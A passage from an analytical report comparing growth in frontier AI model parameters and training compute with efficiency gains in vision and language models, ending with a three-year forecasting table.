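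The most reliable estimate of growth in total parameters is 1.6-fold per year from 2020 to 2026, or a doubling about every 18 months. The parameter counts at both endpoints are published, and the period is long enough to smooth out the reversal. New releases would not change the estimate much. A 6-trillion-parameter Grok 5 from xAI at the end of 2026 would raise it to 1.7-fold per year, and a 10-trillion-parameter model would raise it to 1.8-fold.

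The sizes of the closed models are the largest uncertainty. If GPT-5.5 is at the bottom of Li's current range, it is smaller than the estimate for GPT-4, and OpenAI's models shrank by about 6% a year between the two. If it is at the top, they doubled in size every year.

### Omdia's figure of 5% a year

In April 2026, Cyprus Mail's *AI model growth slows as smaller systems gain momentum* (2026) reported a much lower rate from the market research firm Omdia. Omdia found that parameter counts in frontier models had grown only about 5% a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021. Omdia didn't name any models or define "frontier" in its announcement, which was carried by BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026).

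Whether the figure is plausible depends on which model the growth is measured from. In January 2021, the leading general-purpose model was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. The largest model was Google's Switch Transformer, a research model with about 1.6 trillion. The table shows the growth from each to spring 2026.

| Definition of the frontier | January 2021 | Spring 2026 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
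| Largest published model, total parameters | Switch Transformer, 1.6T | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6T | 0% |
| Largest model including Musk's figures, total parameters | Switch Transformer, 1.6T | Grok 4, 3T | 13% |
| Leading general-purpose model, total parameters | GPT-3, 175B | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6T | 52% |
| Leading general-purpose model, active parameters | GPT-3, 175B | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 49B | −21% |

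Omdia's figure of 5% a year falls between the first two rows, so it makes sense as the growth in the size of the largest model anyone had built. It doesn't fit the growth in total parameters of leading general-purpose models. If they had grown 5% a year from GPT-3's size, they would have reached only about 227 billion parameters by spring 2026, a seventh of DeepSeek V4 Pro's count.

The hundredfold rise before 2021 appears to be the step from GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, to GPT-3, a factor of 117. A forecaster who measures early growth up to GPT-3 and later growth from the Switch Transformer would miss the ninefold increase between those two models. Growth from GPT-2 to the Switch Transformer was about a thousandfold.

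Alexander Harrowell, an analyst at Omdia, links the slowdown to agents, which get some of their performance from software tools instead of larger models. Agents may partly explain the slowdown in 2026, but the largest drop in the series came in 2024, before they were widely used, and Erdil doesn't mention tools when explaining that drop. The 5% figure is also out of date, because Kimi K3 came out less than three months after the Omdia report. From the Switch Transformer to Kimi K3, the largest published model has grown by about 11% a year.

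## Comparing the two rates

Efficiency gains in vision keep pace with frontier growth if, when frontier models grow by some factor, the parameters needed for a fixed accuracy fall by at least that factor over the same period. For example, if frontier models triple in size, vision models must reach the same accuracy with at most a third of the parameters.

Both rates have to be in the same unit, and a factor per year is the simplest. For a halving time in months,

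yearly saving = 2^(12 / halving time)

The 32-month halving time from DeiT-B to ViT-5-S is an efficiency gain of 1.3-fold a year. Total parameters at the frontier grew 1.6-fold a year from GPT-3 to Kimi K3. Over six years, these rates compound to an efficiency gain of about 5-fold and parameter growth of about 17-fold.

### The same dates for both trends

The table shows four vision comparisons alongside frontier parameter growth over the same dates. The frontier model for April 2022 is Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model announced that month. The ranges for vision account for errors in the scores and, for CoAtNet and MaxViT, the difference between the published and rebuilt networks.

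| Dates | Vision comparison | Saving per year | Frontier comparison | Growth per year | Does vision keep pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 to April 2022 | CoAtNet to MaxViT | 1.1 to 2.9 | GPT-3 to PaLM or GPT-4 | 1.8 to 3.9 | Only near the top of its range |
| April 2022 to August 2024 | MaxViT to RMT-S or CoAtFormer-T | 1.3 to 1.7 | PaLM to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 or GPT-4 | 0.7 to 1.7 | Probably |
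| April 2022 to February 2026 | DeiT-III to ViT-5 | 1.1 to 1.3 | PaLM to Kimi K2 or Grok 4 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Only on published frontier sizes |
| December 2020 to February 2026 | DeiT-B to ViT-5-S | 1.3 | GPT-3 to Kimi K2 or Grok 4 | 1.4 to 1.7 | No |

In the first window, the published results give a 2.4-fold saving in ten months, less than the 3.1-fold growth in parameters from GPT-3 to PaLM. If the growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is spread evenly over time, however, parameters only doubled in those ten months, which is less than the published saving. The rebuilt networks, with a saving of as little as 1.1-fold, fall short of both growth figures.

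Vision does better in the second window because the leading language models became smaller than PaLM. Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters, and Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion. Vision would have kept pace with them even without any parameter savings. If the frontier is instead defined as the largest model of the period, GPT-4 with an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, growth was 1.7-fold a year, and the hybrids match that only at the top of their range. Their result also depends on CoAtFormer's accuracy, which is unconfirmed. Without CoAtFormer, the best small network of the period is RMT-S, which reduces parameters by a factor of about 1.8 compared with MaxViT, or 1.3-fold a year.

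For plain transformers, the result depends on whether Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 4 is right. ViT-5 needs 1.6 to 2.0 times fewer parameters than DeiT-III. Kimi K2, with a published count of 1 trillion, has 1.9 times as many parameters as PaLM, an increase that the base-size ViT-5 just matches. By Musk's figure, Grok 4 would have 5.6 times as many as PaLM, which is more than ViT-5's gain at any size.

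The last row gives the best single answer because its five-year span smooths out the burst of vision papers around 2021 and the shrinking of language models in 2024. Over that period, the number of parameters needed for a fixed accuracy fell by a factor of 3.9, while the parameter counts of frontier models grew by a factor of 5.7 to 17. Better training methods account for part of that reduction, so architecture alone contributed less.

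Changing the definition of the frontier can still reverse the answer. Active parameters fell between GPT-3 and Kimi K3, so any efficiency gain keeps pace by that measure. Gains also keep pace with the 5% annual growth since 2021 that BizTechReports reported from Omdia, because even the slowest vision series improved faster.

### Fixed accuracy against rising capability

The vision rate measures how quickly the model size needed to reach a fixed accuracy shrinks. The frontier rate measures how quickly the largest or most capable models grow, and those models became much more capable as they grew. The largest vision models also grew, by 4.6-fold a year from late 2020 to early 2023, faster than any frontier growth in the table. The apparent contrast between shrinking vision models and growing general models therefore comes partly from measuring them differently.

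The tasks also differ. ImageNet only tests whether a model picks the right label for an image, while a frontier model writes software, answers questions and reads documents. A design that saves parameters on one task may not save them on the other. SwiGLU, a gated component common in language models, lowered ViT-5's accuracy.

The two trends also don't drive each other. A better image classifier gives a developer no reason to build a smaller or larger language model, and GPT-4 would presumably have been the same size without MaxViT. A forecaster who finds that efficiency gains in vision have fallen behind parameter growth therefore can't conclude that frontier models will keep growing.

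The comparison is easier to defend as a thought experiment about whether better designs could offset growth in size, because vision has a long public record of how fast designs improve under controlled conditions. If language models had gained parameter efficiency at vision's rate of 1.3-fold a year, the gain over the six years from GPT-3 to Kimi K3 would have been about fivefold. A developer could then have matched GPT-3 with 35 billion parameters, or built Kimi K3 at its actual 2.8 trillion and achieved what would have taken about 14 trillion with 2020 methods.

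Efficiency gains offset parameter growth only if developers stop at a fixed level of capability, and mostly they haven't. When they pursue greater capability, the gains and the growth multiply instead of cancelling.

### Vision encoders inside multimodal models

Vision efficiency could affect the size of frontier models more directly, because many of them contain a vision model. An encoder turns the image into features, a small connecting network converts the features into tokens, and the language model processes those tokens alongside the text. If encoders made up much of a frontier model's parameters, efficiency gains on ImageNet would shrink the whole model.

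Vision encoders make up very little of the largest models. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a flagship model with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, and an encoder of about 400 million. Moonshot AI lists a 401-million-parameter encoder for Kimi K3. The last column below shows how much the whole model would shrink if a better design halved the encoder's parameter count.

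| Model | Total parameters | Encoder | Encoder's share | Reduction if the encoder halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 401M | 0.014% | 0.007% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 235B | about 400M | 0.17% | 0.09% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 241B | 6B | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.1B | 576M | 7% | 3.5% |
| Ministral 3 3B | about 3B | 410M | 12 to 14% | 6 to 7% |

Halving Kimi K3's encoder would remove 200 million parameters and leave about 2,799.8 billion. At the frontier growth rate of 1.6-fold a year, a model of that size would gain 200 million parameters in a little over an hour.

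Encoders also don't have to grow with the rest of the model. LabIndex's *Kimi K2.7 Code* lists a 400-million-parameter encoder for the trillion-parameter model, so Moonshot AI kept the encoder the same size when it nearly tripled the total parameter count for Kimi K3. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes one frozen encoder shared by models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), which checked encoder sizes against the released configuration files, reports that Qwen3-VL uses the same type of encoder in models from 8 billion to 235 billion parameters.

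InternVL3.5 is an exception. It uses a 300-million-parameter encoder in its smaller models and a 6-billion-parameter one in its two largest. Halving the larger encoder would cut total parameters by only about 1% in the 241-billion-parameter model, but by about 8% in the 38-billion-parameter model.

The vision encoder accounts for a larger share of the parameters in small models, where a saving could matter for running the model on a phone or a robot. The figure of 576 million parameters for Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder comes from *VITAL* (2026), a medical model built on Qwen3-VL-8B. It is higher than the encoder's nominal 400 million, probably because it includes the layers that pass image features to the language model.

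The encoder's share of the arithmetic is higher than its share of the weights. Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of image features into one token, so the encoder processes four patches for every image token passed to the language model. Excluding attention between tokens, each image token takes roughly 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 billion multiply-adds in the encoder and 22 billion in the language model. The encoder therefore does about 7% of the arithmetic needed to process an image, and it isn't used while the language model generates the answer.

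Many designs that set records on ImageNet haven't reached vision-language models. Wang and colleagues observe that Qwen3-VL still uses essentially the plain ViT. *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) did test three sizes of MaxViT as encoders, and scored the complete systems on answering questions about images and locating objects in them.

| MaxViT encoder | Overall score, 224 pixels | Overall score, 384 pixels |
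|---|---|---|
| 119M | 53.38 | 54.00 |
| 212M | 55.79 | 57.28 |
| 475M | 55.79 | 56.23 |

Increasing the encoder from 212 to 475 million parameters did not raise the score at 224 pixels and lowered it by about a point at 384. A developer could have cut the parameter count by more than half by choosing the middle-sized encoder instead of the largest, with no new architecture. The gain from larger images can't be attributed to resolution alone, because the 384-pixel encoders also had extra training on ImageNet-1K.

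### The densing law

It is fairer to compare frontier growth with parameter efficiency in language models than in vision models. The best-known estimate is the "densing law" from *Densing Law of LLMs*, a paper by researchers at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. A model's density is the size of an equally capable reference model divided by the model's own size, so a 4-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference has a density of 3.

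No reference model exists at every size, so the researchers estimated its performance in two steps. They trained six small models, of 5 million to 828 million parameters, on varying amounts of text and fitted a formula for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the correct answers:

loss = a × N^(−α) + b × D^(−β)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The small models were too weak to score above chance on most tests, so the researchers used stronger open models to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to test score. Reversing both steps converts any model's score into a loss, and that loss into an equivalent size. For the last step, they fixed the reference model's training data at one trillion tokens.

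The researchers applied this density measure to 29 open models released from February 2023 onwards, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Meta's first Llama had a density below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. A line through the record-setting models shows density doubling roughly every 3.3 months, or increasing about 12-fold a year. *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, reports an update to April 2025 with a doubling time of 3.5 months, or 11-fold a year.

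One of the paper's examples compares two models without using a reference model. MiniCPM-2.4B, released in February 2024, matched or beat Mistral-7B, which was released four months earlier and has about three times as many parameters.

Language models' efficiency gains, at 11-fold a year, far exceed frontier growth on any of the definitions above. That figure isn't directly comparable with vision's 1.3-fold, because the vision comparison fixed the training images while the language comparison let training text grow. Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and the paper attributes much of the rise in density to more and better data. The reference model is always trained on one trillion tokens, so any gain from training on 15 trillion counts as greater density. Extra data has the same effect in vision, where additional pretraining images let CoAtNet-2 outperform a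 much larger MaxViT.

Benjamin and Lawrence raise this objection too, asking whether the law reflects "ever more compute being spent on smaller models". They also criticize the calibration on tiny in-house models, the lack of controls for obvious confounders, and statistical choices that they say inflate the significance of the result. The researchers behind the law concede that the rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models, and that some developers have trained on material close to the test questions. Such training matters more than usual here because the line follows only the record-setting models, so one inflated score can raise it.

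Despite the trend towards denser models, most language models made by pruning or distilling larger ones were less dense than the originals. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser. The densing-law team suspects that the compressed models hadn't been trained for long enough. In vision, DINOv3's largest student kept nearly all its teacher's performance with an eighth of the parameters.

Comparing models at a fixed score seems to confirm the rate. Scientific American reports that the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion by 2024. That is a 142-fold reduction, or about 12-fold a year if the models were two years apart.

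But the starting point is too large, because DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, had already scored about 67.5% in March 2022. Starting from Chinchilla, the saving is 18-fold, or roughly 4-fold a year. Starting a vision series with NFNet, which was large for its accuracy, overstates the saving in the same way. A 4-fold yearly saving is still well above the 1.6-fold annual growth in frontier models' parameters, so language efficiency keeps pace on standard tests even at a much slower rate than the densing law's.

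### Why rare facts don't compress

The result is different for obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li fitted recall scores to both size and release date for 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026:

score = constant + 0.149 × log₁₀(parameters in billions) + β × months

Halving a model's parameters lowers its score by 0.149 × log₁₀ 2, or about 0.045. If better methods offset a halving every 3.5 months, β would be about 0.0129. The fitted value was 0.0013, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033, so Li found no clear improvement at a fixed size.

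The same numbers convert into a yearly saving:

yearly saving = 10^(12β / 0.149)

The densing law implies an 11-fold gain per year. The fitted estimate is 1.3-fold, with an interval from 0.9-fold, a slight loss, to 1.8-fold. The data therefore rule out the densing law for rare facts but not a slow gain, and a gain as slow as vision's would be hard to tell from no gain. An earlier version of the study, with different scoring and 96 models, found a slightly negative trend, which is another reason not to treat the 1.3-fold estimate as real progress.

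Benjamin and Lawrence, who rejected Li's size estimates for closed models, found that this result held up. They allowed for differences between vendors and between model families, dropped the variants that reason at length, and tried both scoring methods. The monthly trend stayed within 0.004 of zero each time. Their only objection to it is Li's claim to have falsified the densing law, which was never meant to cover the recall of rare facts.

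Both findings can be true because a model uses its parameters for both skills and facts. A skill such as long division takes one procedure that works for countless inputs, and better training can find a more compact version of it. An obscure fact such as a founding year has to be stored as it is. Storing a year that could be anywhere from 1500 to 2025 takes about 9 bits, and experiments suggest that language models hold only 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A better design can free up parameters that skills used to occupy, but it can't make the facts much smaller.

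Small models have improved enormously on MMLU even though it tests knowledge, so their gains don't divide neatly between knowledge and reasoning. MMLU's questions cover material found in many textbooks, so the answers appear often in a small model's training data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that MMLU-Pro, a harder version, is an intermediate case. Larger models keep more of an advantage on it than on a set of difficult mathematics problems, where small models come closer to the limit.

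Efficiency gains can offset a smaller parameter count in mathematics or programming, where a model released a year or two later can match a much larger predecessor. But developers still have to add parameters if they want a model to recall more obscure facts without looking them up. This recall depends on total rather than active parameters, which may be one reason developers have kept raising total counts while using only a few per cent of the weights for each token.

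## Forecasting compute from these trends

From GPT-3 to Kimi K3, total parameters rose 16-fold and active parameters fell by about 40%. Over almost the same years, the highest estimate of training compute for any model rose about 3,000-fold. Projecting compute from either parameter count would have underestimated this growth by a factor of more than 100, because training compute also depends on how much data a model processes.

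### The training-compute rule

For a language model, a simple rule combines the two:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Each multiply-add counts as two operations, and including the backward pass triples the total. Compute can rise substantially while model size stays the same, as it has with Meta's Llama models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
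|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70B | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ operations |
| Llama 3 70B | 70B | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations |

Compute rose 7.5-fold between the two, and a record of parameter counts would show no change at all.

The rule covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), until recently most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later phase that shapes a model's behaviour and reasoning. Post-training compute has grown quickly since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so forecasters have to add it separately for newer models.

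### Growth in training compute and in chips

Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. This growth can be split into higher spending and better hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold yearly growth, which does not include gains in algorithmic efficiency.

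Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* tested this kind of extrapolation on past models. If training compute had grown four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ operations, the largest model would have used 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations by March 2023 and 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ by December 2023. GPT-4, released that March, used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵, and Google's Gemini Ultra, released that December, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵.

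The same test works less well in 2026. The highest estimate in Epoch AI's database is now about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Our World in Data reported in December. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 would have reached 1.9 × 10²⁷ by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, and fivefold growth nearly 8 × 10²⁷. Compute grew about 3.6-fold a year between the two models. This may understate the growth, because about half the notable models in the database have no compute estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. GPT-3 was also an unusually large starting point, whereas Epoch AI fits its fivefold trend to the top five models.

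Chip capacity is growing more slowly than training compute. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The installed stock of chips, which matters more for what developers can run, grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An earlier estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chip production* put that growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

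The compute used in training runs has grown faster than the world's stock of chips partly because runs last longer. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that training time grows 1.4-fold a year. Fivefold annual growth in compute therefore requires computing power at any one moment to grow about 3.6-fold a year (5 / 1.4). The stock grows 2.6-fold a year, so the largest run's share of it rises about 1.4-fold a year (3.6 / 2.6). Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends training runs will reach that length around 2027. If they stop lengthening then, fivefold growth would require the share to rise 1.9-fold a year (5 / 2.6), or sevenfold in three years.

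Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and users combined, which leaves some room for growth. But if that share grew sevenfold, it would reach 70% to 105% of the world's capacity. Fivefold growth is therefore closer to an upper limit for the next few years than to a central forecast, unless chip production speeds up.

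### What developers do with the savings

A compute forecast can estimate how much compute it will take to reach a fixed capability, such as today's best ImageNet accuracy, or how much developers will use for their largest models. Better algorithms lower the first amount. The second depends on developers' budgets and the supply of chips. Efficiency gains need not lower it, because a developer who can train the same model with a tenth of the compute can instead use the full amount to train a better one.

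GPT-5 is the best recent example of efficiency lowering compute at the frontier. It probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Reasoning methods had made it possible to cut pretraining roughly tenfold at the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI had little time to apply the new methods to a larger model, so it released a smaller one.

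The reduction applied only to the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute still rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, and it appears to have been right. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is nearly twice the 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4, previously the largest known run. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure also rose, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

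How much the extra compute appears to achieve depends on the measure. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a developer on a fixed budget with one whose budget grows exponentially, when both benefit from better chips and algorithms. It proves that the gap between them eventually closes on any score with a ceiling, such as ImageNet accuracy. On a measure without a ceiling, the gap can persist or widen.

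If the richer developer's model makes errors on 0.1% of tasks and the other developer's on 1%, their accuracy differs by only 0.9 percentage points, but the second model makes ten times as many mistakes. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard scaling law, halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. If users need very low error rates, developers have a reason to keep buying compute long after accuracy has levelled off.

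### Three years ahead at a fixed accuracy

For the first kind of forecast, the calculation is short. If the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every h months, then after three years

compute needed = compute needed today × 2^(−36 / h)

The table applies this to a hypothetical vision model that takes 10²² operations to train today.

| Source of the rate | Halving time | Reduction in three years | Compute needed |
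|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu, fast end | 4 months | 512-fold | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, average | 9 months | 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁰ |
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 4.8-fold | 2.1 × 10²¹ |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, slow end | 25 months | 2.7-fold | 3.7 × 10²¹ |
| Plain transformers, base size | 45 months | 1.7-fold | 5.7 × 10²¹ |
| Plain transformers, small size | 70 months | 1.4-fold | 7.0 × 10²¹ |

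The published interval alone gives a range from under 3-fold to about 500-fold. The fast end, a four-month halving time, is hard to believe as a lasting rate. Over the 83 months that Hernandez and Brown studied, it would have cut compute almost two-million-fold, but they measured a 44-fold cut. A nine-month halving time would have cut compute about 600-fold, which is also far more than they measured, although their method mostly left out gains from better training procedures.

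The two rows for plain transformers, from DeiT-III to ViT-5, measure model size. Size is roughly proportional to training compute only when two plain transformers process the same number of tokens per image for the same number of epochs. A design that reached the target accuracy in half as many epochs would halve its training compute without changing the parameter count. Shorter training contributed a factor of 22 to Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold saving, so a rate based on size can miss most of the progress.

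### A vision rate in a forecast of transformative AI

The nine-month estimate has already served in a much more ambitious forecast. In 2023, Epoch AI published its Direct Approach model, which estimates when developers will have enough compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The model first estimates the compute required, using a scaling law for language models and an assumption about how long a text an expert judge would need to tell a model's scientific writing from a scientist's. It then projects the compute available each year:

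effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic gain

The model's baseline for algorithmic gain was the ImageNet study's rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775. Over three years, that interval gives a gain of between 5-fold and 211-fold.

Epoch AI didn't assume that progress towards transformative AI would match progress in vision. It multiplied the baseline by a "domain transfer multiplier", which came from a poll of its own staff:

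gain after t years = 10^(0.4 × multiplier × t)

The multiplier in the model's appendix has a median of 0.66, so the staff expected somewhat slower progress than in vision. This reduces the three-year gain from 16-fold to about 6-fold. A cap, also from a poll, limits the total gain to about 160,000-fold in the median case, which is too high to matter over a few years.

The multiplier has a large effect over long periods. A multiplier of 0.66 gives a gain of about 70-fold over seven years, while 1.2 gives about 2,300-fold. The model's headline result was a median date of 2029 and a 57% chance by 2030, though Epoch AI said the output didn't represent its overall view. A large part of that forecast therefore depended on a staff poll about how well a rate from ImageNet would carry over.

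Anyone reusing the model should check which numbers they copy, because the appendix was probably never updated. It centres the baseline on 0.55 orders of magnitude instead of 0.4, with a spread that matches the staff poll Epoch AI used before adopting the ImageNet estimate. It also keeps a range for spending growth that Epoch AI replaced in October 2023.

### Whether language models support the transfer

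The first large estimate for language models was close to the vision rate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in vision. In the Direct Approach model, this ratio corresponds to a multiplier of 1.2.

Anson Ho's later review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, covers studies by Scher (2025); Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025); and a second team led by Ho (2025). The ranges below are 95% intervals, except Scher's, which is an 80% interval.

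| Study | Yearly gain | Range | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 27-fold |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | 27-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 216-fold |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 8,000-fold |

Ho's own best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. That gain would require a transfer multiplier of 2.5, about twice the top of the staff poll's 80% range.

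These studies all infer progress from published models, whose training compute is often uncertain. Ho accepts that the selection bias Whitfill described could mean growth was up to nine times slower than the 2024 study estimated. A more direct comparison implies a moderate gain of two- to fivefold a year, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on the MMLU test with the same training compute.

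Similar rates can also describe different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates with halving times between six and eight months, and argues that their agreement is misleading. Two are for training compute, while the third is for the cost of running a model and mostly reflects distillation.

The language evidence therefore supports the vision rate as a rough order of magnitude, but it doesn't show that the two rates have the same cause. Ho suspects that much of the gain in language came from better data, including text written by larger models, and most estimates leave out the compute those models used. The ImageNet study, by contrast, attributes most of the gain in vision to algorithms that use compute better.

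### Gains that depend on scale

In November 2025, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues challenged these rates at a more basic level. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. The team trained small language models and removed improvements one at a time, including newer activation functions, normalisation, position encodings and optimisers. Most made less than a twofold difference.

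The baseline was an LSTM, the leading kind of language network before the transformer, which reads text in order and keeps a memory of what came before. Multiplying the separate gains since the LSTM gives a predicted 21.7-fold improvement, but a model with all of them was 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM. Including published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

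Gundlach and colleagues then tested whether the gains grow with compute. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text, and fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute C:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove. A larger α means extra compute lowers the loss more. α was 0.093 for a modern transformer, 0.089 for one with 2017 components, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The newer components therefore barely change how a transformer scales, but both transformers scale better than the LSTM.

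Setting the two losses equal shows how the advantage grows:

compute saving ∝ C^(1 − 0.067 / 0.093) = C^0.28

Each tenfold increase in compute makes the transformer's saving about 1.9 times larger. The saving was 7.9-fold at an easy loss target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute of leading models in 2017 gives a saving of about 77-fold.

Switching to the Chinchilla rule, which calls for smaller models trained on more text, also saves more compute at larger scales. At 2023 compute levels of about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the gains since the LSTM add up as follows.

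| Change | Compute saving in 2023 |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold |
| Other improvements, including mixtures of experts | 2.6-fold |
| Total | about 3,360-fold |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the decade of progress may have yielded a gain of about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years.

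The total is extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute, a step Ho calls heroic. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, while keeping the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ operations unchanged, moves the total from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. The LSTM-to-transformer and Chinchilla changes still account for most of the progress under that test, so the explanation for the progress is more reliable than the estimate of its size.

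Whether a trend appears can also depend on the reference model. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers gains about 63% in efficiency a year when measured against an LSTM, but gains nothing after an initial twofold improvement when measured against an ordinary transformer. Both calculations use the same designs, with only the compute growing over time.

It is hard to extrapolate from small vision models to frontier models because efficiency gains can change with scale. Training MaxViT-S on ImageNet-1K takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is roughly 35 million times higher. A design that saves half the compute at the smaller scale could save much more at the larger one, or nothing. Plain vision transformers overtook ResNets only with large datasets, while MaxViT's parameter saving over CoAtNet-3 shrank as the dataset grew.

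### Replies in 2026

If efficiency gains depend on scale, progress would slow when compute stops growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimated this slowdown in August 2026, using an earlier version of the Gundlach study. With compute growing as it actually did, efficiency doubled about every seven months from 2017 to 2025. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, it doubled about every 13 months, and nearly all of the gain came from the switch to transformers. Forethought also argues that the study underestimates scale dependence, because later work found that mixtures of experts save more at larger scales, by 7-fold or 20-fold instead of 2-fold.

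The difference matters for rules that limit compute. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations, and its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After three years at that rate, a run at the cap would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today. If efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, it would match one of about 7 × 10²⁴, and the cap would stay effective for longer than its drafters expect.

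To find the source of the missing gains, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven training recipes, from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo 2 (2025), with seven public text collections from the same years, and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, which overstates their joint effect, as happened with the components of ViT-5.

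Patel and Han's yearly figure is about half of Ho's threefold figure. They name small scale as one reason, and their tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions. They also doubt that careful filtering helps large models as much as small ones, which have less capacity to waste on poor text. More important for a forecaster who starts from vision, the ImageNet-1K record holds the training images fixed, so it excludes the source of most of the gain Patel and Han measured.

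Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use separate rates of efficiency gain for different scales in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which studies whether AI could speed up its own development. They take the rates from the Gundlach study, which gives 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. Over three years, these come to 3.4-fold and 16-fold. The frontier figure equals the vision baseline in the Direct Approach model, but it is for large language models and is not derived from ImageNet.

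### A procedure for the forecast

The first step is to define the quantity being forecast, including the task, the performance level and whether the compute is for training or use. "AI compute needs" is too vague because some of the quantities it could mean are falling and others are rising. The table gives starting points for forecasting four common quantities over three years.

| Quantity | Starting rate | Central change | Range |
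|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute for a fixed vision accuracy | Halves every 16 months | 5 times less | 1.7 to 40 times less |
| Parameters for a fixed vision accuracy | Halve every 32 months | 2.2 times fewer | 1.4 to 3.5 times fewer |
| Training compute for a fixed language capability | Falls 3-fold a year | 27 times less | 3 to 1,000 times less |
| Compute of the largest training run | Grows 3.6-fold a year | 47 times more | 18 to 125 times more |

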